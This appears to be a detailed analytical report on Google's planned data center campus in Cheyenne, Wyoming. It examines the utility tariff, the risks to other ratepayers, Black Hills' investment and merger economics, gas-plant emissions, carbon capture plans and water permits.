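Costs could also shift to other customers without being called exit costs. If Cheyenne had grown in the meantime, the utility might offer to keep the plant to serve everyone and charge customers for its remaining value of $500 million. That would be fair if customers needed the plant and could not get the same capacity for less. If an equivalent plant would sell for $200 million, they would be paying $300 million too much.

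The published tariff has no exit fee for power plants. An LPCS customer can leave on ten days' notice, "subject to fulfilling any contractual obligations". The proposed transmission charge includes an exit fee, but that charge recovers transmission costs, so the fee presumably would not cover a gas plant. Protection against the loss in the example therefore has to come from Google's contract. Black Hills would have been reckless to sign without a termination payment or an equivalent, but the terms are not public.

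Plants that the utility doesn't own can create the same problem. Cheyenne Light has to pay Tallgrass for the hub's output. If Tallgrass recovers its $7 billion over 20 years with an 8% return, it needs roughly $700 million a year, about twice what the whole Black Hills group has recently earned annually. Cheyenne Light is too small to make those payments without Google, so the contracts almost certainly end Cheyenne Light's duty to pay when Google's ends, or require Google to guarantee the payments.

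Other customers' protection also depends on which Google company signed the agreement. The subsidiary Jupiter Star Holdings owns the campus and may have few other assets. If Jupiter Star is the utility's customer, a termination payment would be much safer if Google itself guaranteed it. The LPCS tariff allows the utility to demand a guarantee, a deposit or a letter of credit, but does not require it to.

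### Do other customers really pay nothing?

In a handout for Cheyenne residents, Black Hills Energy promises "no added costs to existing customers". The company told Cowboy State Daily that the tariff creates "a clear separation" between data centers and ordinary rates (*Wyoming Wrestles With Unprecedented Power Demand From Massive Data Centers*, 2026).

Its main evidence is that Cheyenne Light has asked to raise its base rates only once in the last decade, while serving about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers. Base rates cover the utility's own plants, lines and running costs. That request led to an increase of about $8 a month for the average household in March 2023, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Wyoming PSC approves rate adjustment for Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power*. Wes Ashton, the Black Hills vice president, told Jean that rates "have held steady as a result" of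 data center investment, but he had no figure for the savings.

A long gap between rate cases is weak evidence that data centers keep prices down. Black Hills Power, the sister utility, serves 2,600 customers in northeast Wyoming, mostly around Upton and Newcastle. It had not requested a base-rate increase there since 2014 when, in August 2026, it asked for one of 32%, or about $32 a month for the average customer, according to *Black Hills Energy wants to hike electric rates 32% in northeast Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026). So the same company can go twelve years without requesting an increase in an area not known for data centers, and the eventual request can still be large.

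#### Charges outside the base rates

Base rates are also only part of the bill. These are the per-kilowatt-hour prices for a household in April 2024, from Black Hills Energy's *Schedule of Rates for Electric Service* (2022), which the company has since updated:

| Part of the price | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Base delivery rate | 7.89 |
| Base energy rate | 3.36 |
| Transmission adjustment | 3.04 |
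| Power cost adjustment | −0.22 |
| Efficiency programs and a tax credit, combined | about 0 |
| Total | 14.07 |

The utility can change the two adjustments without a new base-rate case. The commission created the transmission adjustment along with the 2023 increase, and the utility updates it every year. The utility applied for a household rate of 2.921 cents per kilowatt-hour in November 2024, according to a notice from the Wyoming Public Service Commission, and 3.575 cents a year later, according to the commission's *Public Notices*. The higher rate would add about $4 a month for a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours, half as much as the only base-rate increase in a decade.

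Data centers did not necessarily cause that rise. A utility also spends money on transmission to replace old lines, reach new power plants, and use other companies' lines. But the rise shows why counting base-rate cases isn't enough to answer the question.

The power cost adjustment covers the difference between what the utility expected to pay for fuel and power and what it actually paid. The Wyoming Public Service Commission rejected an increase of 0.468 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2017 and approved one of 0.246 cents in February 2022. Microsoft and industrial customers took part in both cases. LPCS customers are exempt from the adjustment for the load they have on that tariff, but Microsoft also has load on ordinary rates, so it has a reason to contest increases there, which gives households a well-funded ally on some questions.

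A large new buyer can also raise the market price of power or gas for everyone, and no tariff prevents that. Google's own plants limit its effect on the power market, but they will burn a lot of gas, which Cheyenne Light's other customers also depend on for electricity and heat. The Rockies produce plenty of gas, so the effect on gas prices may be small.

#### Dividing shared costs

The rule that each customer pays its own costs is easy to apply to a substation that serves only Google, but harder to apply to a new line that Google needs and that also makes the rest of the grid more reliable. Suppose such a line costs $100 million. If the utility assigns the cost to Google, other customers pay nothing. If it treats the line as part of the common grid, they pay about $20 million if Google's full load is counted, or $43 million if only its 590 MW of grid service is counted. Ashton says data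 centers' investments improve reliability for everyone. That is a real benefit, but the same argument could justify counting more lines as shared.

The cost of staff and offices raises a similar problem. The tariff's example assigns industrial customers $3.0 million a year in administrative costs, and payments from LPCS customers reduce that by about $481,000, or 16%. This shows how the tariff can save other customers money.

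The remaining costs work out to about $3.68 a month per kilowatt of load. At that rate, Google would pay almost $80 million a year for its 1.8 GW, about 27 times the industrial customers' whole administrative bill. The utility won't need that much more staff, so Google has probably negotiated a far lower rate. The actual amount matters to other customers, but only the parties and the regulators can see it.

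#### How far the record reaches

Jean reports that no large customer of the utility has yet left or scaled back. The tariff has therefore operated only in years of growth, when a new data center could probably have used any equipment that another one gave up. If AI companies cut back together, the utility could lose several customers at once and find no replacements.

The track record also comes from much smaller loads than Google's. Subtracting the 215 MW of ordinary load from the 439-MW record load leaves roughly 224 MW for data centers and cryptocurrency miners, though ordinary load may have changed since the last rate case. Google's full load would be about eight times as large.

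Most of the earlier growth also relied on power bought on the market. Microsoft and Meta buy this power through the utility, which has built no dedicated plants for them. If one of them left, the utility could stop buying the power, but it would still have to pay for a gas plant if Google left. Its experience with Microsoft and Meta is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in Google's case.

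Rocky Mountain Power, another Wyoming utility, can't provide a comparison either. It has permission to use a similar tariff but hasn't done so, according to people close to the industry cited by WyoFile. Outside Wyoming, *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) finds it difficult to determine how much households pay for data centers' infrastructure or gain from it.

The company's claim of "no added costs" looks right for the direct costs of the data centers it has served so far. The tariff's rules are better evidence for this than the small number of rate requests. It is much less certain that the claim will also hold for market prices, shared lines and an early exit by Google.

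### Google's pledge and its confidential contract

Ehsan notes that Google's November pledge to pay for 100% of its power covers only the Wyoming site. The pledge matches a broader commitment that Measured AI quotes, in which Google says it will structure its deals to "cover 100% of the costs of the power we use".

Google's pledge covers only the power "we use," so on its own it would not make Google pay off a plant it no longer needs after leaving. Google's contract for the fuel cells is take-or-pay, which means Google must pay even if it doesn't take the power. A similar clause in the contract with Cheyenne Light would protect other customers much better than the pledge does.

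Jean reports that regulators, consumer advocates and legislators in Wyoming have often praised the tariff. That praise is for the tariff in general, though, and most of it must have come before the terms of Google's deal were public. The consumer advocate and the industrial customers are more cautious about the transmission charge, and in August they had not yet taken a position on it.

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings on data centers for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They argue that a utility has an incentive to offer a data center a low price, because the utility profits from the new investment and can recover the shortfall from customers who have no other supplier. A confidential contract makes such a discount hard for outsiders to detect. Cheyenne Light's tariff partly answers this criticism, since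 its rules for assigning costs are public. But the management fee and other important terms are in the confidential contract, which could also contain a discount.

The commission can read the contract, which is a safeguard if it has the staff and time to check the numbers. Other customers may have less access. In Utah, a group of large energy users asked to see material reserved for regulators in a Rocky Mountain Power data center case. The Utah Public Service Commission denied the request and approved a settlement in April 2026 (*Docket No*, 2026).

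Wisconsin has been more open than Wyoming about the terms that matter most. In May 2026 its commission changed a contract between the utility Alliant Energy and Meta, which is building a data center in Beaver Dam. Meta must cover the full cost of the plants and lines attributable to it, make minimum payments, and pay if it ends the contract early, according to Dorsey's *May Energy Law Month in Review* (2026). The commission also told Alliant to put these protections in a separate tariff for future data centers. Wyoming's commission could require the same of Cheyenne Light and publish the exit terms without revealing what Google pays for power.

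## What Black Hills invests, earns and risks

Black Hills plans to own $1.8 billion of gas plants to serve Google, after a decade of supplying data centers mostly with electricity it bought. The plants could earn shareholders about $90 million in their first full year, under the assumptions set out below. But Black Hills merged with NorthWestern Energy in November 2026, so its original shareholders would share that profit with NorthWestern's former shareholders.

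### Three ways to serve a data center

Cheyenne Light can buy power for a data center on the market, buy it under a long-term contract with a plant's owner, or generate it at its own plant.

The utility first relied on market purchases, which is how it supplies Microsoft, according to WyoFile's *Utilities brace for staggering power demands from AI data centers in Wyoming*. Microsoft pays what the power costs, so the utility's profit has to come from the management fee in the LPCS tariff. Contracted generation works the same way, except that the utility commits to a particular plant for years.

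When the utility owns a plant, its profit comes from the return on its rate base, which includes the plant. If shareholders supply half the money at a 10% return, a $100 million plant earns them $5 million in its first year, while reselling $100 million of power at cost earns them nothing.

| Service model | Part of Google's supply | Source of profit under the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Market purchases | Probably some of the grid service of up to 590 MW | Management fee |
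| Contracted generation | About 2.1 GW, mainly Tallgrass's turbines and AEP's fuel cells | Management fee |
| Plants the utility owns | The $1.8 billion of gas plants, probably the basis of most of the grid service | Return on the investment |

The Google agreement will make Black Hills' revenue a poor guide to its profit. Tallgrass and AEP together need roughly $1.1 billion a year to recover their investments. If all of that passes through Cheyenne Light's accounts, Black Hills' revenue will jump, but its profit from the agreement will come only from its fee and the plants it owns.

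### What the fee could be worth

When Black Hills agreed to serve Meta in July 2024, its then chief executive, Evans, called the arrangement a "capital-light service model". The company said data centers contributed 5% of earnings per share and expected them to contribute about 10% over the next five years.

That forecast gives a rough value for the fee. Black Hills expected to earn about $4.35 per share in 2026 and had an estimated 76 million shares, so 10% of its earnings would be $33 million a year. Spread over the 600 MW of data center load in its later five-year plan, that is $55 per kilowatt a year. The tariff's example fee of $6.01 per kilowatt a month comes to about $57 a year after federal income tax. The close match may be partly luck, since the 10% and the 600 MW come from different years.

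At $55 per kilowatt, Google's 1.8 GW would bring in $99 million a year, more than the $1.8 billion of plants would, and with almost no investment. Google has probably negotiated a much lower rate, and the tariff gives the utility little reason to charge the fee on load that its own plants serve. When an analyst asked about this kind of estimate on an earnings call in late 2025, management agreed with the general direction but said the contribution per megawatt varies from contract to contract, according to *Black Hills Corp (BKH) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language transcript and summary of the call. The $99 million is best treated as a ceiling, though a quarter of the rate would still bring in about $25 million a year.

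### How $1.8 billion compares with the old capital plan

As of February 2026, Black Hills planned to invest $4.7 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Fintool, a site that summarizes company filings. The plan included 600 MW of data center load from Microsoft and Meta, out of a pipeline of more than 3 GW.

The $1.8 billion is very likely additional to the plan Black Hills Corp. had already published. On its call with investors in late 2025, the company said it would add data center projects to the plan only once customers had signed, and Google signed eight months after the plan was published. In its results release for the same quarter, the company likewise treated earnings from new generation and transmission for data centers as a gain on top of the plan.

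If the Google project doesn't overlap with the old plan, total planned spending rises 38% to $6.5 billion. Average annual spending would rise from $940 million to as much as $1.3 billion, depending on how much of the work falls after 2030. The utility needed little of its own generation to serve the 600 MW in the old plan, so Google's contract clearly departs from the capital-light model.

### The yearly return

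It is unclear what return Google's contract allows, or how much of the $1.8 billion will be shareholders' money. American utilities commonly fund about half of a plant with equity, and regulators have recently allowed returns of just under 10% on that half. Using 50% and 10% as assumptions:

- shareholders' investment: $1.8 billion × 50% = $900 million
- first-year profit: $900 million × 10% = $90 million

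The profit would be $77 million with 45% equity and a 9.5% return, or $104 million with 55% equity and a 10.5% return. For comparison, the old Black Hills expected to earn about $330 million in 2026.

The profit normally shrinks as customers pay off the plant. If Google repays the investment in equal yearly amounts over 20 years, half is left after ten years, and the yearly profit has fallen to $45 million. The total profit over 20 years is about $945 million. Google and Black Hills could also have agreed on level total payments, which would spread the profit more evenly.

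### The merger with NorthWestern

Black Hills and NorthWestern announced their merger on August 19, 2025. Bloomberg's *Black Hills to Merge With NorthWestern in $3.6 Billion Deal* (2025) linked it to growing electricity demand from data centers. NorthWestern's shareholders would receive Black Hills shares instead of cash, and the companies expected the merger to raise earnings in its first year, according to Alexander (2025).

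After Nebraska approved the merger in May 2026, South Dakota's regulators approved it in June, according to KOTA-AM's *South Dakota Regulators Approve Utility Merger* (2026). The closest decision was in Montana, where the commission gave final approval on November 10. Ambarian (2026), in *Montana PSC approves NW Energy-Black Hills Energy merger in split vote*, called this one of the last hurdles. The vote was 3–2, according to MATR's *Montana’s Public Service Commission approved a $15.4 billion merger* (2026). The $15.4 billion apparently covers both companies, including their debt, while Bloomberg's $3.6 billion covers only NorthWestern's shares.

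The merger is complete, and shares of the combined company, Bright Horizon Energy, began trading under the symbol HZN on November 16. The company serves 2.2 million customers in eight states, according to secwatch.observer's *Black Hills–NorthWestern all-stock merger closes* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. NorthWestern's shareholders received 0.98 of a new share for each share they held, or about 60.2 million in total.

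The merger gives Black Hills' shareholders about 44% of the combined company and of its earnings from Google. The companies set the exchange ratio in August 2025, when the Cheyenne project had no confirmed customer, so these shareholders gave up part of the Google profit without getting a better ratio for it. In return, they have a larger company behind the investment and bear a smaller share of any loss.

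The merger also changed the leaders who have to carry out the contract. Brian Bird, who ran NorthWestern, is now chief executive in place of Evans, whose team negotiated with Google. Marne Jones, who oversaw operations at Black Hills, is chief operating officer, and Black Hills chose six of the eleven directors, so there is some continuity.

### Earnings per share

Bright Horizon has about 136 million shares, so the $90 million is worth much less per share than it would have been to Black Hills alone. The result also depends on how the company raises the $900 million of equity:

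| Case | Shares | Added earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hills without the merger, no new shares | 76 million | $1.18 |
| Bright Horizon, no new shares | 136 million | $0.66 |
| Bright Horizon, selling $900 million of new shares at $60 | 151 million | $0.16 |

The last row assumes that Bright Horizon would otherwise earn $4.35 per share, the amount Black Hills expected to earn. The $60 share price is roughly what the merger's $3.6 billion value implied for Black Hills in August 2025. At $80, the company would need to sell fewer shares, and the gain would be $0.28.

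The actual gain will probably fall between $0.16 and $0.66, because the company can fund some of the equity from profits it doesn't pay out. The amount it can fund this way is uncertain. Black Hills had raised its dividend for 56 years in a row, according to Fintool, and continuing to do so would leave less cash for construction. Bright Horizon has room to sell shares, because it raised the number it may issue from 100 million to 300 million with the merger, leaving more than 160 million unissued.

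Spread over four years, a gain in that range would add roughly one to four percentage points to annual growth in earnings per share. Black Hills' long-term growth target was 4% to 6%. The owned plants' effect on earnings could therefore be large or modest, depending mostly on financing. Any management fee would add to that gain and require almost no new shares.

The agreement has little effect on 2026 earnings. On August 5, Black Hills forecast earnings of $4.25 to $4.45 per share for the year, against an average analyst estimate of $4.33, as Hupp (2026) reports in *Black Hills (NYSE:BKH) Updates FY 2026 Earnings Guidance*. Despite the word "Updates" in the headline, the range had not changed since February. Google signed after the third quarter had ended, so that quarter's results include no profit from serving the data center. Google's demand does not start to rise until 2027, and Black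 Hills' forecasts for 2028 and later will be the first to give much information about the contract.

Black Hills was nonetheless on the New York Stock Exchange's list of top gainers on October 7, the day after the announcement, according to Investorideas Newswire. Each $1 rise in the share price added about $76 million to the company's market value. Investors had known about the 1.8-GW project for months, so the rise probably reflected the news of a signed customer, a term running to 2048, and the amount Black Hills would invest in its own plants.

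### Microsoft, Meta and the pipeline

Google is by far the largest customer, but Cheyenne Light's business with other data center customers is also growing. In Black Hills Corp.'s *BKH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in February, management said that Meta was ramping up its new data center and that Microsoft's demand was still rising. The November agreements that Howland reports add to Microsoft's share.

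It is unclear which service model the new Microsoft agreements use. If the utility keeps buying Microsoft's power on the market, the agreements will bring in fees but require little investment. According to New Project Media, Microsoft's current expansion is called Bronco Filly and is near the Cheyenne Prairie Generating Station, on the southeastern edge of the city. Microsoft is paying for the expansion's new substation, so the utility will normally earn no return on it.

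Related Digital's separate campus in Cheyenne is a smaller customer, and Black Hills serves its first phase. The campus could reach 302 MW of computing load, of which CoreWeave has leased 88 MW, according to Related Digital (2025).

The rest of the pipeline is harder to value. Black Hills raised its estimate from 1 GW to 3 GW in late 2025. The 1.8-GW campus that Crusoe and Tallgrass had announced a few months earlier probably accounts for most of the increase. Google's 1.8 GW and the 600 MW from Microsoft and Meta would make up 2.4 GW of the February total, leaving only about 0.6 GW for other customers.

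In November, company officials again reported a near-term pipeline of 3 GW, plus 2.5 GW of emerging opportunities. The combined 5.5 GW is over twelve times the utility's record peak demand. If the 3 GW still includes Google, customers have already signed for most of it. If not, the utility is negotiating for more new load than it has ever contracted.

Black Hills said in February that its pipeline contained only "high-quality data center companies" with which it was actively negotiating under nondisclosure agreements. This standard is stricter than counting every inquiry, but a company in negotiations can still choose another state. Black Hills presumably applies a looser standard to the 2.5 GW of emerging opportunities.

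### Construction costs and delays

A 10% overrun on the gas plants would cost $180 million, twice their expected first-year profit. The contract determines who pays. Under the LPCS tariff's actual-cost rule, Google would normally cover an overrun, and Black Hills shareholders would earn a return on the larger investment. Google had good reason to resist this rule, because it gives the builder little incentive to save money. If the contract has a fixed price or a cap, shareholders would lose some or all of the $180 million.

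Late equipment is a smaller risk to profit. Utilities usually add the cost of financing a plant during construction to the amount they later recover, so a delay mostly postpones the profit. A delay would cost shareholders more if Black Hills promised Google power by a certain date and has to pay damages or buy expensive replacement power. Google's refundable advances helped the utility order equipment early, which makes a delay less likely. The public terms include the years of the ramp but not what Black Hills owes if it misses them.

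### Dependence on a few customers

Google, Microsoft and Meta would together provide about 18% of Bright Horizon's profit, with $90 million coming from Google's plants and $33 million from Microsoft and Meta. For Black Hills alone, the share would have been 29%. Both estimates exclude any fee from Google, which would raise the shares.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are unusually strong customers. All three can afford to pay their bills through a long slump, unlike CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to grow. Google also can't move its buildings, but it could decide that it needs less computing there, and a downturn in AI could affect all of the utility's data center customers at once.

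The disclosed terms do not cover this risk, so shareholders depend on the exit terms in the confidential contract.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies compare a utility's yearly cash flow with its debt. A big construction project worsens that ratio for several years, because the company borrows before the plant brings in any money. In this example, with invented numbers, a utility borrows $900 million for its half-debt-funded plants:

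| | Before construction | Just before the plants start | Plants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash flow | $650 million | $650 million | $830 million |
| Debt | $4.5 billion | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Cash flow as a share of debt | 14% | 12% | 15% |

The extra $180 million of cash flow is $90 million in profit and $90 million in depreciation that the customer pays. The project eventually improves the ratio, but rating agencies could downgrade the company before then. After a downgrade, lenders would charge more for new debt, including debt for projects unrelated to Google. The company could avoid a downgrade by selling more shares, but this would again cause the dilution shown in the earnings table.

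The power purchases also strain Black Hills' credit, because rating agencies often count part of a utility's long-term purchase contracts as debt, since the utility has to keep paying the plant's owner. The agencies should count much less of Cheyenne Light's payments to Tallgrass if Google's contract guarantees them, but the disclosed terms include no guarantee or other protection for the credit rating. The merger also eases the strain, because the project is smaller relative to the combined company.

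### Plants that outlast the contract

A gas plant can run for 35 years or more, but the agreements end in 2048. If the plants start at the beginning of 2029, Google will use them for at most 20 years. The speed at which it pays for them decides who bears the risk afterward:

| | Paid off over 20 years | Paid off over 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Google's yearly payment for depreciation | $90 million | $51 million |
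| Unpaid balance at the end of 2048 | $0 | about $770 million |

In the first case, Black Hills has a working plant that Google has paid for, and any later earnings from it are a gain. In the second, Black Hills needs a new contract, a buyer, or permission to charge other customers for a 20-year-old plant. The plant's value will depend on gas prices, carbon rules and the cost of competing sources at that time, none of which anyone can forecast well today.

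A careful utility would insist on the faster schedule or on a final payment from Google. Google might accept, since $39 million a year is small next to a $17 billion campus. But the 2048 end date creates this risk, and no other public term affects it.

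## Emissions, carbon capture, water and land

All the plants that will supply Google's campus run on natural gas. At full load they will probably release 4 to 5 million tons of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year, about half of what the state's air permit allows. Google and its partners plan to capture CO2 from the fuel cells, but they have announced only a study of capturing it from the turbines. The data center should need little water, although the campus's permits allow far more than Google says it will use.

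### The air permit

The July 2 permit lists the site's potential greenhouse gas emissions as 10.4 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year, according to Measured AI. (CO2-equivalent converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.) The site could also emit enough of nine regulated pollutants to require a federal review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. This review applies to large new sources in places where the air meets national standards, and it requires the owner to install the best available pollution controls and model how the exhaust will spread. Similarly, under the Wyoming Division of Air Quality's *Chapter 06 permitting requirements* (2018), an applicant has to show that a plant will not significantly worsen existing air quality.

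Two of the modeled pollution levels are very close to the legal limits. Fine particles, which can reach deep into the lungs, are at 96% of the annual standard. Nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the airways, is at 99.7% of the one-hour standard. The nitrogen dioxide figure includes pollution from other sources as well as the new plants.

Permit models usually assume that every machine emits its maximum during the worst weather in several years, so the air will normally be cleaner than the model predicts. But a margin of 0.3% is much smaller than the likely error of any such model. The permit therefore requires a network of air monitors within 180 days of startup, which must run for at least three years.

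Most of the nitrogen dioxide comes from the turbines, because nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine in a hot flame. The fuel cells don't burn their gas and produce very little. The narrow margin could therefore complicate Tallgrass's pending request to install 56 turbines instead of 42, since the state has to check the new set against the same standard. If Black Hills builds its own gas plants nearby, or the campus grows toward the 10 GW that Crusoe and Tallgrass once advertised, the new plants will have almost no room left under the one-hour standard.

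### Likely emissions

A permit's greenhouse gas figure is what a site could emit if its equipment ran as much as the permit allows all year. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* notes that gas plants in Texas usually emit less than such estimates. In Cheyenne, actual emissions should be far below the permit figure because many of the turbines are temporary or serve as backup.

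Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of CO2. A plant's efficiency then determines how much it releases per megawatt-hour:

| Plant | Assumed efficiency | CO2 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle units | 55% | 0.36 tons |
| Fuel cells | 50% | 0.40 tons |
| Small turbines | 35% | 0.57 tons |

The next table applies these rates to a finished campus with a 1.8-GW peak load. The low and high cases again use load factors of 70% and 90%. In both cases, the fuel cells run at 90% of their capacity and the large units supply the rest.

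| Per year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from fuel cells | 5,500 gigawatt-hours | 5,500 gigawatt-hours |
| Electricity from the large units | 5,500 gigawatt-hours | 8,700 gigawatt-hours |
| CO2 from fuel cells | 2.2 million tons | 2.2 million tons |
| CO2 from the large units | 2.0 million tons | 3.1 million tons |
| Total CO2 | 4.2 million tons | 5.3 million tons |

That is 40% to 51% of the permit's figure, and roughly what a million American cars emit. The full 10.4 million tons would also be hard to reach, because the plants would emit only about 9 million tons if they burned all the gas that Tallgrass's new lateral pipeline can deliver, every day of the year.

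Emissions per megawatt-hour will be highest at the start, when small turbines may have to supply the first building alone. At an average load of 405 MW, powering that building would emit about 2 million tons of CO2 a year with small turbines and 1.3 million with the large units. Google has a similar arrangement in Texas, where Crusoe applied to build a 933-MW gas plant for two buildings on a campus it is developing with Google, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The plant could emit up to 4.5 million tons of CO2 a year. If it ran at full power all year, that would be 0.55 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the rate for small turbines. Cheyenne's permanent plants should emit considerably less per megawatt-hour.

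These estimates leave out gas that leaks before it reaches the site. Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate much more than the same weight of CO2. In the high case, each percentage point of leakage from wells and pipelines would add the equivalent of about half a million tons of CO2 a year, based on methane's warming effect over 100 years.

### Why the fuel cells come first

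Turbine exhaust is only about 3% to 4% CO2. The rest is mostly nitrogen from the air. To capture the CO2, a plant typically runs the exhaust through a liquid that absorbs it and then heats the liquid to release it. This takes large equipment and a lot of heat, which a combined-cycle plant could otherwise use to make electricity.

Because a fuel cell keeps the air and the fuel apart, the exhaust on the fuel side contains almost no nitrogen. *Project Tembo*, a page in an online directory of carbon storage projects, puts the concentration of CO2 at about 12 times that of ordinary exhaust. The directory is a weak source, but its number is roughly consistent with the chemistry. When methane reacts completely, it forms one molecule of CO2 for every two of water, so a third of the exhaust is CO2. A capture plant therefore has to treat about three cubic meters of this exhaust to collect one cubic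 meter of CO2, compared with 25 or more of turbine exhaust. Cooling the fuel cell exhaust removes most of the water.

The advantage depends on the design. Fuel cells don't use up all their fuel, and standard units mix the leftover fuel with the spent air and burn it, which dilutes the CO2 again. A unit built for capture has to keep the two streams separate.

### How much the capture plan covers

In July 2025, Crusoe and Tallgrass said that a nearby storage hub would provide "long-term carbon capture solutions" for the gas turbines, according to Inside Climate News. By January 2026, Crusoe was telling the county only that the first phase would use gas, with a possible route to CO2 storage later. Google's November plan makes a firmer commitment, but only for the fuel cells. Ehsan reports that Tallgrass's Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub will store most of the fuel cells' emissions, while capture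 on the turbines is still under engineering study.

The fuel cells make up about a quarter of the 2.7-GW portfolio, but they should run nearly all the time and supply 39% to 50% of the campus's electricity. AEP had not published a capture rate in October, according to Williams, and "most" could mean anything above half. These are the results for two possible rates:

| Share of the fuel cells' CO2 captured | CO2 stored per year | CO2 still released per year |
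|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 million tons | 2.9 to 4.0 million tons |
| 90% | 2.0 million tons | 2.2 to 3.3 million tons |

Even at 90% capture, the plan would cut the site's emissions by less than half. Compressing the CO2 for transport would also use some electricity, which is not included in the table. Williams reports that AEP is aiming for "near-zero lifecycle carbon output" from the fuel cells. That would require a very high capture rate and very little leakage from the gas supply.

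### Where the CO2 would go

To store CO2, an operator compresses it until it is nearly as dense as a liquid and pumps it into porous rock deep underground, beneath a layer that CO2 can't easily pass through. In the United States this requires a permit for a Class VI well, a category created for permanent CO2 storage. In Wyoming, the state's Department of Environmental Quality issues these permits.

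Tallgrass already has much of what it needs. The hub's filings cover six wells designed to take a total of 5.1 million metric tons of CO2 a year, according to an August exchange between Measured AI and its readers. At a 90% capture rate, the fuel cells would use about a third of that capacity. The federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has also approved Tallgrass's use of the pore space, the tiny gaps in the rock, under 480 acres of Laramie County. The hub is a compression station that receives CO2 from other companies' plants and sends it to the wells. In August, the only two plants connected to it were in Nebraska.

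*Project Tembo* describes the CO2 traveling to the hub through Tallgrass's Trailblazer pipeline, but the campus would still need a line to reach that pipeline. Measured AI had found no filing for such a line by August, and the hub's permits did not mention a power plant in Laramie County. Those documents predate Google's announcement, so Tallgrass may have filed since. The capture equipment also has no public start date. AEP's 2028 tax credit deadline applies only to the fuel cells, so the plant could run for years before capture begins.

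A federal tax credit provides a financial incentive to complete the plan, however. It pays $85 for each metric ton of CO2 that a qualifying project stores, or about $150 million a year for 2 million US tons.

Capturing emissions from the large turbines would be a much bigger step. In the high case, capturing 90% of emissions across the whole site would produce 4.3 million metric tons a year for storage, or 85% of what the six wells can take. Tallgrass would then have little space left for its Nebraska customers unless it drilled more wells.

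### Google's climate goals

Williams writes that Google has committed to running on carbon-free energy in every hour by 2030 but still relies largely on matching its annual use with renewable purchases. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatt-hours from a gas plant on a still evening, and its owner buys 100 megawatt-hours from a wind farm that ran the night before. All of that electricity would count as renewable under annual matching, but none of it would under hourly matching.

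The deadline for the hourly carbon-free goal is the same year that the Cheyenne campus is supposed to reach full demand. All three power sources that Google named in November use gas, and at most half of the campus's electricity will come from plants with carbon capture. Google can still buy wind power elsewhere to offset the campus in its annual accounts, but that won't make the Cheyenne supply carbon-free hour by hour.

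Google says it supports gas with carbon capture because it needs clean power that is available at any time. In *Our first carbon capture and storage project*, Google announced that it would buy most of the output of a gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, and said it hoped to make the technology more accessible and affordable. Michael Terrell, its head of advanced energy, similarly said that another capture partnership aimed to bring new capture methods to market and learn quickly, as Google had done with other energy technologies, according to ESG Today's *Google Adds Gas + Carbon Capture to Data Center Clean Energy Portfolio*. KR Sridhar, Bloom Energy's chief executive, said in Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026) that big technology companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture". He has a commercial interest because his company sells the fuel cells.

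This argument is stronger for Illinois than for Wyoming. The Decatur plant is supposed to capture about 90% of its CO2. In Cheyenne, the large turbines will start without capture, and they may emit more than the fuel cells. Still, a working capture system on 702 MW of fuel cells would give the industry useful experience, because it has built very few systems of this kind.

Critics object to both the use of gas and the missing details. Williams argues that nobody can call the fuel cells carbon-free without open accounting of methane leaks and capture performance. In Floodlight's article on Texas, the analyst Martos warns that the many new gas plants for data centers risk "locking in fossil fuel for the foreseeable future". The concern applies to Cheyenne too, because Google's agreements run to 2048 and the plants could operate longer.

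### The Minnesota agreement

Google chose a very different supply for a data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, earlier the same year. *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals* (Kobor, 2026) announced an agreement with the utility Xcel Energy that will add 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and 300 MW of battery storage to Xcel's grid. Google will pay all the costs of its electric service there and give $50 million to a program that places smaller batteries around the grid. The 300 MW of storage will be iron-air batteries from Form Energy, which release energy by rusting iron and recharge by reversing the process. Form designs them to run for about 100 hours, long enough to cover several days of weak wind.

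If the wind farms average 40% of their capacity and the solar farms 20%, they will produce about 5,300 gigawatt-hours a year. That is 37% to 48% of what the Cheyenne campus is likely to use, so Google would need two to three times as much wind and solar to match the campus's annual consumption.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cheyenne. Xcel is a large utility with many power plants, so it can keep the Pine Island data center running when the wind drops and the batteries are empty. Some of that power will come from fossil fuels. Cheyenne Light is too small to back up Google's load, so Google has to bring nearly all of its own backup, which gas plants can provide at any hour. Minnesota also requires its utilities to supply carbon-free electricity by 2040, and Wyoming has no such law.

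Gas plants needed for backup don't have to run all the time. Southeastern Wyoming is one of the windiest parts of the country, and customers can include renewable sources and batteries in their supply under the LPCS tariff. If Google added 1,400 MW of wind near Cheyenne and the large gas units reduced their output whenever the wind blew, the site would avoid up to 1.8 million tons of CO2 a year. That is nearly as much as capturing 90% of the fuel cells' emissions would avoid, and Google could do both. In 2025 Crusoe and Tallgrass mentioned future renewable projects at the site, but Google's November list of power sources included none.

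### Water permits and water promises

The campus will use groundwater and no city water. Its seven filings with the Wyoming State Engineer's Office allow a combined 620 to 645 million gallons a year, approximately, according to Measured AI. Two wells account for nearly all of that volume. One is for construction, and its water right expires on December 31, 2030. The other is permanent and may pump 315 million gallons a year for industrial uses that include cooling. It may draw from the Lance or the Fox Hills, which are deep rock formations, but not both.

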